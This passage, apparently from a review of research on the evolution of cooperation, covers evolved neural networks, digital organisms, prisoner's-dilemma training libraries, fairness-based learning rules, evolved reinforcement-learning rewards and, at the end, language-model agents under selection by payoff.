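Akçay (2018), in *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*, calls cooperation "self-limiting" when it creates selection against the conditions that allowed it to evolve. In his model, each new agent connects to its parent, some of its parent's contacts and a few other agents at random. Cooperation evolves if random connections are rare, because cooperators then interact mostly with other cooperators. But once cooperation is common, almost any additional connection raises an agent's payoff. Selection therefore favours agents that connect more widely, until defectors can reach enough cooperators to take over.

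A cost for each connection can prevent this collapse, but the resulting cooperative population can have lower average fitness than a less cooperative one without the cost. At moderate or high connection costs, increasing the benefit of cooperation first raised cooperation and then reduced it, because larger benefits made random connections more attractive.

In the basic cycle too, agents can go on cooperating while the population loses what protected them, because successful cooperation removes the defectors that made retaliation useful. But tit-for-tat disappears by drift, whereas selection drives the change in payoffs in Stewart and Plotkin's model. Raising B from 3 to 8 in that model takes at least 50 mutations, and selection favours every one of them while cooperation lasts. A larger population would speed up the change in payoffs, because more payoff mutants would appear and each would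 still be likely to spread, but it would not speed up the loss of tit-for-tat.

Recovery also differs. Tit-for-tat players and friend-focused agents can both return after defectors have taken over. But in Stewart and Plotkin's model, defectors earn nothing regardless of the values of B and C, so selection does not restore the original benefit-to-cost ratio. If cooperation returns, it starts from a lower ratio than before, and selection begins to reduce it further.

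## Cooperation in evolved neural networks and digital organisms

In the models covered so far, researchers choose the form of a strategy in advance, such as a list of rules or a set of probabilities. A neural network leaves more of this to evolution. Its behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which neuroevolution improves by mutation and selection instead of gradient descent, the method used in most AI training. Researchers can therefore use evolved networks to test whether cooperation still goes through cycles when nobody has built tit-for-tat (TFT), unconditional cooperation (ALLC) or unconditional defection (ALLD) into the model.

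### How a network evolves in a repeated game

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, gave each agent a small network with two inputs, the payoffs that the agent and its partner received in the previous round. The output is the probability that the agent cooperates in the next round. Up to ten "cognitive" nodes connect the inputs to the output. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and converts the sum z into a number between 0 and 1 with the function

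1 / (1 + exp[−z]).

The output node does the same with the values it receives. A cognitive node can also have a context node, which stores the cognitive node's last value and returns it as an extra input in the next round. This lets a network respond to a partner's behaviour over many rounds without keeping a list of moves. A separate inherited trait determines the first move, and an agent with no cognitive nodes repeats that move every round.

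In each generation, all 50 agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. An agent's fitness was its average payoff per round minus a penalty that grew with the number of nodes in its neural network. Fitter agents were more likely to reproduce, and mutations changed the offspring's weights or added and removed nodes. The payoffs were T = 7, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 1, which make this a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5. Fitness included no separate reward for cooperating, so selection acted on cooperation through its effect on payoffs.

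### Cycles among evolved networks

McNally and colleagues ran ten simulations of 50,000 generations each, long enough for cooperation to collapse and recover repeatedly. Cooperation rose when many agents responded to their partners' behaviour. Networks that always cooperated then spread, which allowed permanent defectors and other exploitative agents to invade. Some invaders were "false cooperators", which cooperate at first and later defect.

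The order was the same as in the three-strategy model, but the individual strategies varied more. The researchers grouped the networks by whether they behaved most like ALLD, ALLC, TFT or win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS). Many of the networks in the TFT group retaliated only after two or more defections, and many in the WSLS group switched to permanent defection against partners that nearly always defected.

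Selection could eliminate retaliation in these simulations without drift, because ALLC had two advantages over TFT. It needs no cognitive nodes, so it avoids the penalty, which works like the complexity cost in the 2005 model. It also makes fewer mistakes. The output function never reaches exactly 0 or 1, and it is harder for a network to stay close to these limits if it must cooperate in some situations and defect in others.

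The penalty particularly disadvantages WSLS, which can stop ALLC from spreading when agents make mistakes. TFT needs only one cognitive node. An agent's own payoff is 6 or 7 if its partner cooperated and 1 or 2 if its partner defected, so a single threshold on that payoff can distinguish the two cases. WSLS must cooperate after the payoff pairs (6, 6) and (2, 2) and defect after (1, 7) and (7, 1). Both sets of pairs average (4, 4), so no threshold on a weighted sum of the two payoffs can separate them. A network therefore needs at least two cognitive nodes to play WSLS.

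Cooperation still rose and fell in populations with larger networks. These populations cooperated less on average (rank correlation −0.23), but their level of cooperation varied more and reached higher peaks. Selection for additional nodes was strongest while cooperation was rising from near zero. In ten further simulations of the snowdrift game, where cooperating is the better reply to a defector, cooperation also rose and fell, but network size made almost no difference to its average level.

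García and van Veelen's theorem for unlimited automata does not automatically cover these networks, because they choose at random in every round. The simulations therefore suggest that cycles also occur outside the cases the theorem covers. But every additional node reduced an agent's fitness, so the simulations do not show what would happen without a penalty for larger networks.

### How encoding changes the level of cooperation

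In *Understanding representational sensitivity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with fingerprints*, Ashlock, Kim and Leahy (2006) varied how evolving agents encoded their strategies, using representations such as neural networks, finite automata and lookup tables. The level of cooperation that emerged ranged from 0% to over 90%, depending on the encoding. These percentages do not measure how long cooperation lasted.

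To find out why, Ashlock and colleagues compared the strategies with a "fingerprint", a mathematical summary of how a strategy performs against a standard opponent. The random starting populations already differed significantly between encodings, and evolution then favoured different kinds of strategies in each.

The way agents are encoded affects how many unconditional agents a starting population contains. An automaton with one state always makes the same move, so a population of them consists entirely of ALLC and ALLD agents. A lookup table with 64 random entries, one for each possible outcome of the last three rounds, has a chance of about one in 10¹⁹ of containing the same move in every entry, so a population of such tables starts with almost no unconditional agents.

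The encoding also determines what a single mutation can do. In a lookup table, a mutation changes the response to one recent history and leaves the others as they were. In a network, the same weight can affect every response. Suppose a very simple network cooperates with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−(10x + h)]),

where x is 1 if the partner just cooperated and 0 if it defected, and h is a weight that evolves. At h = −5, the network plays almost exactly like TFT. It cooperates 99.3% of the time after cooperation and 0.7% of the time after defection. A mutation that raises h to −3 increases these figures to 99.9% and 4.7%.

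This mutation makes the agent more forgiving, but it also reduces accidental defections after mutual cooperation, so selection favours it in a cooperative population. If h keeps rising, the agent eventually forgives so often that defectors can invade. In a very long game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, this happens once the agent forgives more than 80% of defections, which corresponds to an h of about 1.4. An agent with a separate instruction for each situation could reduce its mistakes without becoming more forgiving.

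Encoding can thus affect how quickly cooperation appears and how quickly retaliation disappears. This is consistent with García and van Veelen's theorem, since a population could go through cycles under two encodings while cooperating over 90% of the time in one and almost never in the other.

### Digital organisms

Some simulations have no payoff table or calculated fitness score. Instead, agents live in a simulated world where they need resources to survive and reproduce. Turchin and Burtsev (2006) built such a model with neural networks in *Evolution of cooperative strategies from first principles*. Each agent's receptors detect its surroundings and internal state, and a single layer of mutable weights connects the receptors to the agent's actions (The Panda's Thumb, *The Evolution of Cooperation*, 2006). The network controls movement, eating, fighting and reproduction, according to the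 CoMSES model library's page of the same name as the paper.

Agents in this world evolved to cooperate in attack and defence. They also evolved three strategies known from theoretical models of animal conflict: hawk (fight), dove (avoid fighting) and bourgeois (fight only as the owner of a resource). Turchin and Burtsev concluded that cooperation can evolve from such simple actions if agents can recognise one another's heritable external markers.

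A marker of this kind can produce assortment, because relatives tend to look alike and an agent can help those that resemble it without remembering how they behaved. However, a mutant could keep the marker and stop helping, while still benefiting from its relatives' cooperation. Turchin and Burtsev's result concerns how cooperation emerges. How long cooperation lasts would depend partly on how quickly such mutants appear and whether groups without them grow faster.

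The organisms in Tierra, a system the biologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, have no separate choice between cooperating and fighting. They are short computer programs that copy themselves in a shared memory and compete for space and processor time. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions. Parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved that had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Later, Ray observed "social" programs that could reproduce only in groups, because they relied on one another's code. Cheaters then evolved that placed themselves between the social programs and took over the processor as it moved from one to the next.

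Tierra shows that cooperation can give cheaters something to exploit even if nobody has designed a social dilemma. But its programs do not retaliate against partners or choose between two moves, so it has no cooperation rate to compare with those of the other simulations. Its cheaters also exploited the way the social programs reproduced, which is a different mechanism from the loss of unused retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma.

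### Collapse as a failure of training

Engineers who want to produce a good strategy can regard a collapse of cooperation as a sign of poor training. Agents that evolve by playing one another train only against the opponents in their population. If all of those opponents cooperate, the agents no longer encounter defection and can lose the ability to respond to it, which they will need later.

Darwen and Yao (1995), in *On evolving robust strategies for iterated prisoner's dilemma*, studied this kind of training, called co-evolution. Each strategy's score depends on the other members of the current population, so the best strategy changes as the population does. They found that co-evolved strategies can over-specialise to their current opponents. *The Exploitation of Cooperation in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* also examined whether strategies evolved this way work against a wide variety of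 opponents or only within their own population.

An alternative is to train agents against opponents that never change. Axelrod did this in 1987 with eight programs. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used more than 170 programs from the open-source Axelrod library. Despite the paper's title, they produced most of their strategies with an evolutionary algorithm. It scored candidates on their matches against the library and created new ones by mutating and recombining the best. By default, it ran for 500 generations with 40 candidates and kept the best ten in each generation.

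The candidates included lookup tables, automata and neural networks. One network had five hidden nodes and used 17 facts about the game so far, such as the opponent's first two moves, both players' last two moves and how often each had cooperated. Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per match and payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

The eleven strategies with the highest median scores all came from training. The best was a lookup table that averaged 2.955 points per round, close to the 3 points for constant mutual cooperation. The network with five hidden nodes averaged 2.912. ALLD beat about 162 of its 175 opponents but was not among the top 15 by score, because mutual cooperation earns more points than winning low-scoring matches. The leading strategies never defected first and retaliated quickly when an opponent defected.

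Tables, automata and networks all performed well in this tournament, so encoding mattered much less than it did in Ashlock and colleagues' populations. One likely reason is that every encoding faces the same opponents when the library is fixed. When members of a population play one another, the encoding also influences which opponents appear, so small initial differences can lead to very different training.

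### What a fixed library can and cannot protect

A fixed library keeps retaliation useful because its defectors never disappear. In a 200-round match with these payoffs, TFT earns 199 points against ALLD, while ALLC earns none. Even if ALLD is only one of 175 opponents, this difference gives TFT an advantage of about 0.006 points per round over ALLC. In a co-evolving population, the advantage falls to zero when the last defector dies out.

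Such a small advantage can easily be outweighed. Suppose agents play mostly one another but meet a permanent defector in a fraction f of their matches. With the payoffs from the earlier sections and δ = 0.75, those matches give TFT an advantage of 0.75f points per round over ALLC. If responding to a partner lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 points per round, TFT stays ahead only when f is above 13%. Frequent mutation also protects cooperation by supplying defectors, but a library supplies them regardless of how the population evolves.

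Harper and colleagues describe mutual cooperation as an unstable evolutionary equilibrium, even though their training led to it. Both can be true because their candidates never played one another during training. A defector could not gain from other candidates losing the ability to retaliate, so the last step of the cycle was impossible. The training method prevented a collapse, so the lack of one does not show that a population of the trained strategies would be stable.

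A library of opponents also protects only the kinds of retaliation that its members provoke. ALLD defects from the first round, so it cannot test whether an agent would still retaliate after ten rounds of mutual cooperation. An opponent that cooperates for ten rounds and then defects could test this. But a finite set of deterministic opponents produces only a finite number of histories against a deterministic agent, so the agent's behaviour in all other situations can change without affecting its score.

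Of the 176 tournament strategies, 53 sometimes moved at random, which helps fill this gap. But any particular long history will still be rare, so selection on the response to it is weak. García and van Veelen's argument therefore applies in a weaker form. A library can keep agents from losing retaliation in the situations it tests, but they can remain vulnerable in others.

Training against a library can also produce over-specialised agents. The lookup table that did best in the normal tournament was not among the top 15 when every move had a 5% chance of being reversed. The five-node network's average score fell from 2.912 to 2.410 with these reversals, while a version trained with mistakes scored 2.534. A human-designed strategy for identifying accidental moves did best, at 2.573. Most of the trained strategies had never trained against it, because they were trained on an earlier version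 of the library that did not include it.

### Trained strategies in a population

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, tested how such strategies fare when they reproduce according to their scores. They put 164 strategies from the same library, two at a time, into populations of 2 to 14 agents and ran the Moran process until one strategy had taken over. They also evolved three new automata, TF1, TF2 and TF3, by selecting for the ability to take over a population that starts evenly split between two strategies. The table ranks a few strategies in populations of 14 by their average results against the others.

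| Strategy | What training rewarded | Rank as a single invader | Rank at resisting a single invader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-state automaton | Total payoff | 1 | Below 16 |
| Five-node network | Total payoff | 5 | Below 16 |
| TF3 | Taking over the population | 16 | 13 |
| TF2 | Taking over the population | 30 | 3 |
| TF1 | Taking over the population | 46 | 2 |
| ALLD | No training | 101 | 102 |

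Strategies trained for total payoff were the best invaders. A single copy of the 16-state automaton took over about 21% of the time, compared with 7% for a neutral mutant. These strategies can cooperate with many different residents, which helps a lone mutant. They were less successful at keeping invaders out once they were common.

TF1 and TF2 resisted invaders by using a handshake, a sequence of moves that identifies an agent's own type. TF1 cooperates twice and then defects once. If its partner does the same, they cooperate afterwards; otherwise TF1 usually keeps defecting. A single invader replaced a TF1 population 0.3% of the time on average, compared with about 4% for TF3, which has no handshake. The handshake evolved because the training rewarded takeovers; Knight and colleagues had not built it into the automata.

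The handshake prevents the usual drift towards ALLC. An ALLC mutant cooperates in the third round, fails the handshake and earns almost nothing against TF1, whereas two TF1 players average 2.99 points per round in a 200-round match. By contrast, the leading strategies from Harper and colleagues' tournament never defect first, so if players make no mistakes, ALLC could spread by drift in a population of any one of them.

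However, TF1's handshake has the same weakness as the opening test described earlier. Once agents that complete the handshake and then cooperate unconditionally have spread by drift, a mutant can complete it and then defect. Knight and colleagues' simulations had no mutation and only two strategies at a time, so this sequence could not occur. The low rate of successful invasions shows that TF1 resists single invaders from the library, but not that it resists an indirect invasion.

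### Newer claims of stable cooperation

Neuroscience News' *Cooperation Emerges Naturally Through Recognition* describes a study in which populations of neural networks reached stable cooperation when agents could recognise and remember individuals. The article presents this as reversing a 75-year-old doctrine, but direct reciprocity requires recognition and memory, and Axelrod's simulated agents already evolved reciprocity in the 1980s. The claim that cooperation lasts is stronger than the claim that it evolves, and testing it requires long runs in which mutation can produce agents that recognise their partners but never retaliate.

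*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (Li, Nath and Al-amin, 2026) also reports robust cooperation. Its simulation framework includes agents that learn from rewards and pass on what they have learned, but the reported population shares are for ten strategies the researchers chose in advance. The subtitle mentions reinforcement learning and a combination of genetic search with CMA-ES, a method that repeatedly samples new candidates around the most successful ones, but the paper leaves both kinds of search to future work.

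In the main experiment, 100 agents played 20 rounds per match with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each move had a 2% chance of being reversed, and the mutation rate was 5%. After 200 generations, agents cooperated about 81% of the time on average over ten runs. Three strategies that remember two rounds made up 61% of the population. With a 20% chance of reversal, about half of the eight runs ended in mutual defection.

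The choice of strategies favours cooperation. Without mistakes, eight of the ten cooperate with copies of themselves, one always defects and one moves at random. A population that switched between them at random, with no selection, would cooperate 85% of the time. The equivalent figure is two thirds for the three-strategy model that García and Traulsen criticised for favouring cooperation in this way.

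Li and colleagues also tested whether the strategies with two-round memories could replace ALLD. All three did so in all 50 runs, but each started at 10% of the population. Over 20 rounds, tit-for-two-tats earns 60 points against itself and 18 against ALLD, while ALLD earns 28 against tit-for-two-tats and 20 against itself. Without mistakes, tit-for-two-tats therefore does better than ALLD once it makes up about 6% of the population. The runs started above this threshold, so they skipped the most difficult stage, when tit-for-two-tats is rarer.

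The mutation rates also make a collapse less likely. In Li and colleagues' study, cooperation stayed between 79% and 83% at rates up to 10%. But the lowest rate above zero was 1%, which was high enough to protect cooperation in Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak's simulations. At a rate of zero, Li and colleagues' populations settled on a single strategy, and no new one could appear to replace it. Longer runs at rates between zero and 1% would better test whether longer memories prevent the cycle or frequent mutation was protecting cooperation.

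## Selecting learning rules that value others' payoffs

In most of the simulations so far, selection acted on the rules agents use to choose their moves. An agent that learns also needs a criterion for which changes in its behaviour to keep, and selection can act on this criterion instead. Agents could then evolve to value their partners' payoffs as well as their own, even if only their own scores determined how much they reproduced. Because they valued their partners' payoffs, they would keep cooperating in some situations where defecting would raise their own scores.

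### Selfish learning and the fairness rule

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulates pairs of agents that keep adapting to each other. Each agent starts with a random memory-one strategy. At each learning step, one agent considers a nearby strategy, whose probabilities of cooperating each differ from the current ones by at most 0.1. It compares how the two strategies would do against its partner's present strategy in a very long game (δ = 0.999). Its learning rule then determines whether it switches.

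Let π_X be the learner's own payoff and π_Y its partner's. A selfish learner switches if the new strategy raises π_X. The alternative is fairness-mediated team learning, or the fairness rule for short, which has two objectives:

- efficiency: raise V_E = π_X + π_Y
- fairness: raise V_F = −|π_X − π_Y|

At each step, the learner pursues efficiency with probability

ω = exp[−(π_X − π_Y)² / (2σ²)]

and fairness otherwise. The parameter σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates, and McAvoy and colleagues used σ = 0.1 in the donation game. If the payoffs are equal, the learner always tries to raise the total. If they differ by 0.1 points, it does so 61% of the time, and if they differ by 0.3 points, only 1% of the time.

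In a long donation game, efficiency and fairness both depend on how often the two agents cooperate. If the learner cooperates in a fraction x of rounds and its partner in a fraction y, their total payoff per round is (b − c)(x + y) and the difference is (b + c)(y − x). Efficiency therefore means more cooperation by either agent, and fairness means cooperating equally often. With b = 2 and c = 1, an agent that cooperates 10 percentage points more often than the other earns 0.3 points less per round. A learner using the fairness rule thus raises cooperation as long as its partner cooperates about as often, and otherwise mostly tries to bring the two rates together.

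### How one fair learner changes a selfish partner

With a benefit of b = 2 and a cost of c = 1, two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation in only about 6% of 100,000 runs, and most of the other runs ended in mutual defection. When one of the two used the fairness rule, more than 99% of pairs learned to cooperate, even at benefit-to-cost ratios much too low for two selfish learners to do so.

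The difference is clearest when both agents start as permanent defectors. A selfish learner gains nothing by cooperating with a partner that always defects, and in the simulations two selfish learners never escaped defection. A learner using the fairness rule tries to raise the total payoff when both agents' payoffs are equal. Here both are zero, so it begins to cooperate occasionally, although this lowers its own payoff.

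The learner's partner now earns more without having changed anything. The learner therefore keeps revising its strategy to reduce the difference, and some of these revisions make its cooperation depend on its partner's. Suppose the learner ignores its own last move, and its probability of cooperating is higher by r after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. Each additional cooperative move then costs the partner c and earns it rb on average. Once r is above c/b, which is one half here, a selfish partner gains by cooperating more.

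The fair learner judges each change against its partner's present strategy. It accepts the initial loss because the total payoff rises, without planning for or expecting anything in return. Unlike a selfish learner, it would not defect against an unconditional cooperator, since defecting would lower the total and make the payoffs unequal.

Learners that pursue only efficiency (the total payoff) tend to become unconditional cooperators, and their selfish partners learn to defect. The learner then earns −1 per round and its partner earns 2, for a total of 1. Retaliating would reduce the total to 0 against the partner's present strategy, so the learner rejects every step toward it, even though retaliation might eventually lead the partner to cooperate. Learners that pursued only fairness reached equal but low payoffs. Learners that combined fairness with their own payoff, instead of the total,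 did about as badly as selfish learners.

McAvoy and colleagues also studied other games, including the stag hunt, in which it is better to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. The table shows how often pairs reached an approximately efficient outcome, and the learning rule that selection favours if agents have a long time to learn.

| Game | T, R, P, S | Two selfish learners | One selfish, one fair | Rule favoured after long learning |
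|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 6% | Over 99% | Fairness |
| Prisoner's dilemma where taking turns is best | 9, 3, 0, −1 | 5% | Over 99% | Fairness |
| Prisoner's dilemma where taking turns is worst | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 3% | 20% | Fairness |
| Stag hunt | 3, 4, 2, 0 | 38% | 60% | Fairness |
| Snowdrift game where mutual cooperation is best | 4, 3, −1, 0 | 25% | 98% | Fairness |
| Snowdrift game where taking turns is best | 9, 3, −1, 0 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Nearly neutral |

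In the prisoner's dilemma where taking turns is worst, only 20% of pairs reached an efficient outcome, even with a fair learner. When one agent cooperates and the other defects, they earn 5 points together, less than the 6 they earn when both defect. A learner trying to raise the total therefore gains nothing by being the first to cooperate.

People may learn in a similar way. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing what their opponent was. With two of the programs, a student gained a third of a cent for every cent that their cooperation added to the program's payoff. If the student always cooperated, the more generous program earned the same as the student, and the other earned much more. Students cooperated about 31% of the time with both programs at first. By the last three rounds, they cooperated 85%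 of the time with the generous program and 33% of the time with the other. Selfish learners would have learned to cooperate with both. When participants in a related experiment knew that they were playing a computer, the difference disappeared.

### When selection favours the fairness rule

McAvoy and colleagues matched agents at random, let each pair adapt for a fixed number of learning steps and then measured their payoffs to let the learning rules compete. Rules with higher average payoffs became more common, according to the replicator equation. Agents reproduced only according to their own payoffs, so any cooperation that emerged was a result of selection for payoff, even though fair learners pursue other objectives.

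The outcome in the donation game depended on how long the pairs had to learn. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning always won, because fair learners gave up some of their payoff before their partners had time to respond. With about 20 to 60 steps, whichever rule was common enough at the start took over. With more than about 60 steps, the fairness rule won from any starting point, even if only one agent in a thousand used it at first.

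The fairness rule won even though selfish learners never earned less on average than their fair partners. This happened because selection compares an agent with the whole population, and two selfish learners do badly together. If learning continues long enough, a fair learner in a selfish population earns close to 1 point per round, while the selfish learners around it average about 0.06. The fairness rule can need even fewer learning steps when agents meet mostly their neighbours, because fair learners then meet one another more often.

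But once fair learners are common, a rare selfish learner also earns close to 1 point, because its partners lead it to cooperate. It falls behind mainly when it meets another selfish learner, so selection against selfish learning is weak until selfish learners become more common. A shorter learning period could also reverse the result. If pairs had only ten steps to adapt, selection would remove fair learners from the same game.

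### What a third learning rule could do

In their paper and its supplement, McAvoy and colleagues let only selfish learning and the fairness rule compete. They paired efficiency-only learners with selfish ones but did not put all three types in one population. Nobody has therefore tested whether efficiency-only learners could replace fair learners by drift, as unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat players, and then allow selfish learners to invade.

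Approximate payoffs suggest that this could happen. The next table assumes that fair and efficiency-only learners always learn to cooperate fully with each other, and that selfish learners always learn to defect against efficiency-only learners.

| Payoff to the rule in this row | Against fairness | Against efficiency only | Against selfish learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Efficiency only | 1 | 1 | −1 |
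| Selfish learning | 1 | 2 | 0.06 |

Fair and efficiency-only learners earn the same when no selfish learner is present. With these payoffs, even a small share of efficiency-only learners gives a rare selfish learner an advantage. In the earlier tit-for-tat example, defectors gained an advantage only when unconditional cooperators made up more than five ninths of the population.

Recovery would also be much easier than in that example. A tit-for-tat player loses the first round to a defector, whereas a fair learner with enough time earns 1 point against everyone. With pairwise comparison at β = 1, a single fair learner in an otherwise selfish population of 100 would take over about 60% of the time. If mutations are very rare, the formula for the time spent in each state gives 97% for the fairness rule and about 1.5% for each of the others, so cooperation would keep collapsing, but only briefly.

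This estimate is sensitive to small differences in payoff. If efficiency-only learners earned 0.1 points more than fair learners in a cooperative population because they settled on cooperation sooner, the share of time spent at the fairness rule would fall to about 77%, and the share at selfish learning would rise to 12%.

The fairness rule could also lose its protection gradually. When both partners cooperate fully, their payoffs are equal and the learner pursues efficiency whatever its tolerance for inequality, σ. A higher σ would then have little effect on the learner's payoff and could spread by drift. With σ = 3, a learner that always cooperates with a permanent defector would still pursue efficiency 61% of the time, despite earning 3 points less per round than its partner. McAvoy and colleagues did not let σ evolve. They tried 100 values in short sets of runs and generally chose the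 one that gave a fair learner the highest payoff against a selfish partner.

Other rules could exploit selfish learners more effectively than the fairness rule does. One example in the supplement is a coercive rule that pursues the total payoff only while the learner earns at least twice as much as its partner. Against selfish learners, it averaged 1.18 points while they averaged 0.59. A coercive learner would therefore do better than a fair learner in a mostly selfish population. However, two coercive learners cannot both earn twice as much as each other, so the rule might stop doing well once it became common.

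In another part of the supplement, 100 agents learned by copying one another's strategies, judging them by selfish or fair objectives. The researchers kept the number of fair agents fixed within each simulation and found that a selfish agent would always have benefited from becoming fair. Agents that valued only efficiency also improved everyone's payoffs, unlike in the paired simulations. An agent that imitates can copy a strategy that others developed for selfish reasons, so it may learn to retaliate even if its own objective would never lead it to do so.

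### Evolved rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) let part of this reward evolve. Their agents were neural networks that played two games on a grid, in groups of five, for 1,000 steps. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the apple field to remove waste from the water supply, for which they receive no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents that pick them too quickly destroy the supply.

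Each agent received a reward for the apples it collected, plus an intrinsic reward that a second, very small network calculated from the recent rewards of all five players. Reinforcement learning changed how the agents behaved, while mutation and selection changed the intrinsic reward in a population of 50.

Groups of agents without an intrinsic reward scored badly, with final totals of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is what a group gets if everyone picks as fast as possible. Giving each agent its own reward network, selected by that agent's score, made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest when groups formed at random. Wang and colleagues concluded that these networks tend to evolve selfishly.

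When agents were grouped by how cooperative they had recently been, they earned high payoffs if they had evolved intrinsic rewards, but the grouping had no effect without those rewards. Meeting other cooperative agents therefore helped only if agents also had a reward that responded to how others were doing.

A different approach worked with random groups. All five players in a game received the same reward network, and the program selected reward networks by the group's total score. It still used individual scores to select the networks that controlled behaviour. These groups did as well as those formed by assortment and agents whose rewards researchers had designed by hand to discourage inequality. In Cleanup, the evolved reward networks mostly rewarded agents for other agents' rewards. Harvest produced a more complex network, perhaps because agents also had to prevent others from taking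 too many apples.

When selection is by group score, the designers have chosen the group's welfare as the criterion, so this is not payoff selection in the sense used here. It resembles a training reward for cooperation, except that the details evolve. The method also prevents the usual form of invasion, because all agents in a group have the same reward network and one with a selfish network can never exploit more altruistic partners.

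Wang and colleagues' separate reward networks evolved to be selfish, while McAvoy and colleagues' fairness rule spread, even though both studies matched agents at random and selected them by their own payoffs. One likely reason is that McAvoy and colleagues' pairs stayed together while they learned, so an agent that made its partner more cooperative benefited from it. In Wang and colleagues' study, groups changed after every game, and a given former partner had only about an 8% chance of appearing in an agent's next game. Much of the benefit of teaching another agent to cooperate therefore went to the rest of the population. Larger groups make this worse because each agent has less influence on what the others learn.

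### Preferences that partners can observe

Economists had already studied how selection acts on preferences. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992, agents choose the actions they prefer but reproduce according to the material payoffs of those actions. Whether concern for others can persist in these models depends largely on whether partners can observe it.

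In an example one-round donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, some agents prefer to cooperate with anyone who shares this preference, and the others are selfish. If preferences are visible, two cooperative agents earn 1 point each when they meet, while every other pair earns nothing, so the cooperative preference spreads. If preferences are invisible, agents that cooperate must also help selfish partners, and they always earn 1 point less than selfish agents.

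In *Nash equilibrium and the evolution of preferences*, Ely and Yilankaya (2001) proved a general result of this kind for randomly matched agents. When selection acts only on the fitness of the actions that agents choose, the population's overall behaviour must be a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are fitness. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. Agents may still have preferences other than maximising their own fitness, but only ones that do not lead them to cooperate.

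Partial information can change this. In 2007, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that a strict Nash equilibrium may become unstable if agents receive, even very rarely, a signal that fully reveals a partner's preferences. However, Pardo (2017) showed in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that all strict equilibria are stable if the signal is almost uninformative, no matter how often agents receive it.

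The single-round donation game illustrates both results. Suppose that a share x of agents cooperate only after a signal that their partner is like-minded, and that selfish agents never cooperate. The signal appears with probability h if the partner really is like-minded and with probability f if the partner is selfish. The cooperative agents earn more than the selfish ones when

x > fc / [(b − c)(h − f)].

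If the signal is never wrong, f is zero and cooperative agents have an advantage however few they are and however rarely the signal appears. With b = 2, c = 1, h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, they have an advantage only if they make up more than one eighth of the population. With the same b and c, they never have an advantage if the signal is less than twice as likely for a like-minded partner as for a selfish one. A selfish mutant that learned to produce the signal would raise f, so cooperative agents are protected only while the signal is hard to fake.

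Visible preferences can also raise an agent's payoff by changing how a partner behaves. In games where agents choose how much to give, giving slightly more than the most profitable amount lowers an agent's payoff very little. If a partner sees this generosity and gives more in return, the agent can gain more than it lost. McAvoy and colleagues review this argument and another in which assortment replaces observation. Agents that tend to meet others with similar preferences may evolve to give some weight, m, to the payoff they would earn if their partner acted as they do. In the single-round donation game, such an agent cooperates when m is above c/b, which is also the degree of assortment at which unconditional cooperators can resist defectors.

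McAvoy and colleagues' agents evolve to value their partner's payoff even though they cannot see which learning rule the partner uses. This is consistent with Ely and Yilankaya's theorem because mutual cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium in a long repeated game. In all of McAvoy and colleagues' examples, two selfish players could also have sustained the payoffs that fair learners reached. The fairness rule makes agents more likely to find such an equilibrium.

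Fair learners need to know how their partner's payoff compares with their own. Wang and colleagues also gave their agents perfect knowledge of one another's rewards, and suggested studying noise and deception in later work. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, a partner that understated its payoff by 0.3 points could cooperate 10 percentage points less often than a fair learner, and the learner would still regard their payoffs as equal.

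## Language-model agents under selection by payoff

The automata and neural networks in earlier sections started from random strategies or from defection. A language model, by contrast, has learned from human writing, and usually from further training by its developer, before it plays its first game. *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas* cites a finding by Fontana and colleagues that earlier models were more forgiving and slower to retaliate than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents built on such models start with cooperative habits, and researchers can test whether these habits survive competition for payoff.

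### What selection copies

Selection in these experiments usually copies a piece of text or the choice of model and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (2023), Suzuki and Arita gave each agent a "gene", one English sentence about its personality, such as "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals". They showed a language model this sentence, the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and one of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds, and asked for the next move. The answers for all 16 histories made up the agent's strategy. The sentences then went through roulette-wheel selection.

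Other experiments copy a written strategy, a one-word instruction such as "selfish", or the model itself. Cooperation among the agents can therefore have three sources. It is trained if it comes from habits the model had before the experiment, instructed if the prompt asks for it, and selected if it becomes more common because cooperative agents earn more. The trained habits may come from human text or general helpfulness training, so the cooperation they produce is not necessarily "directly trained" as defined earlier.

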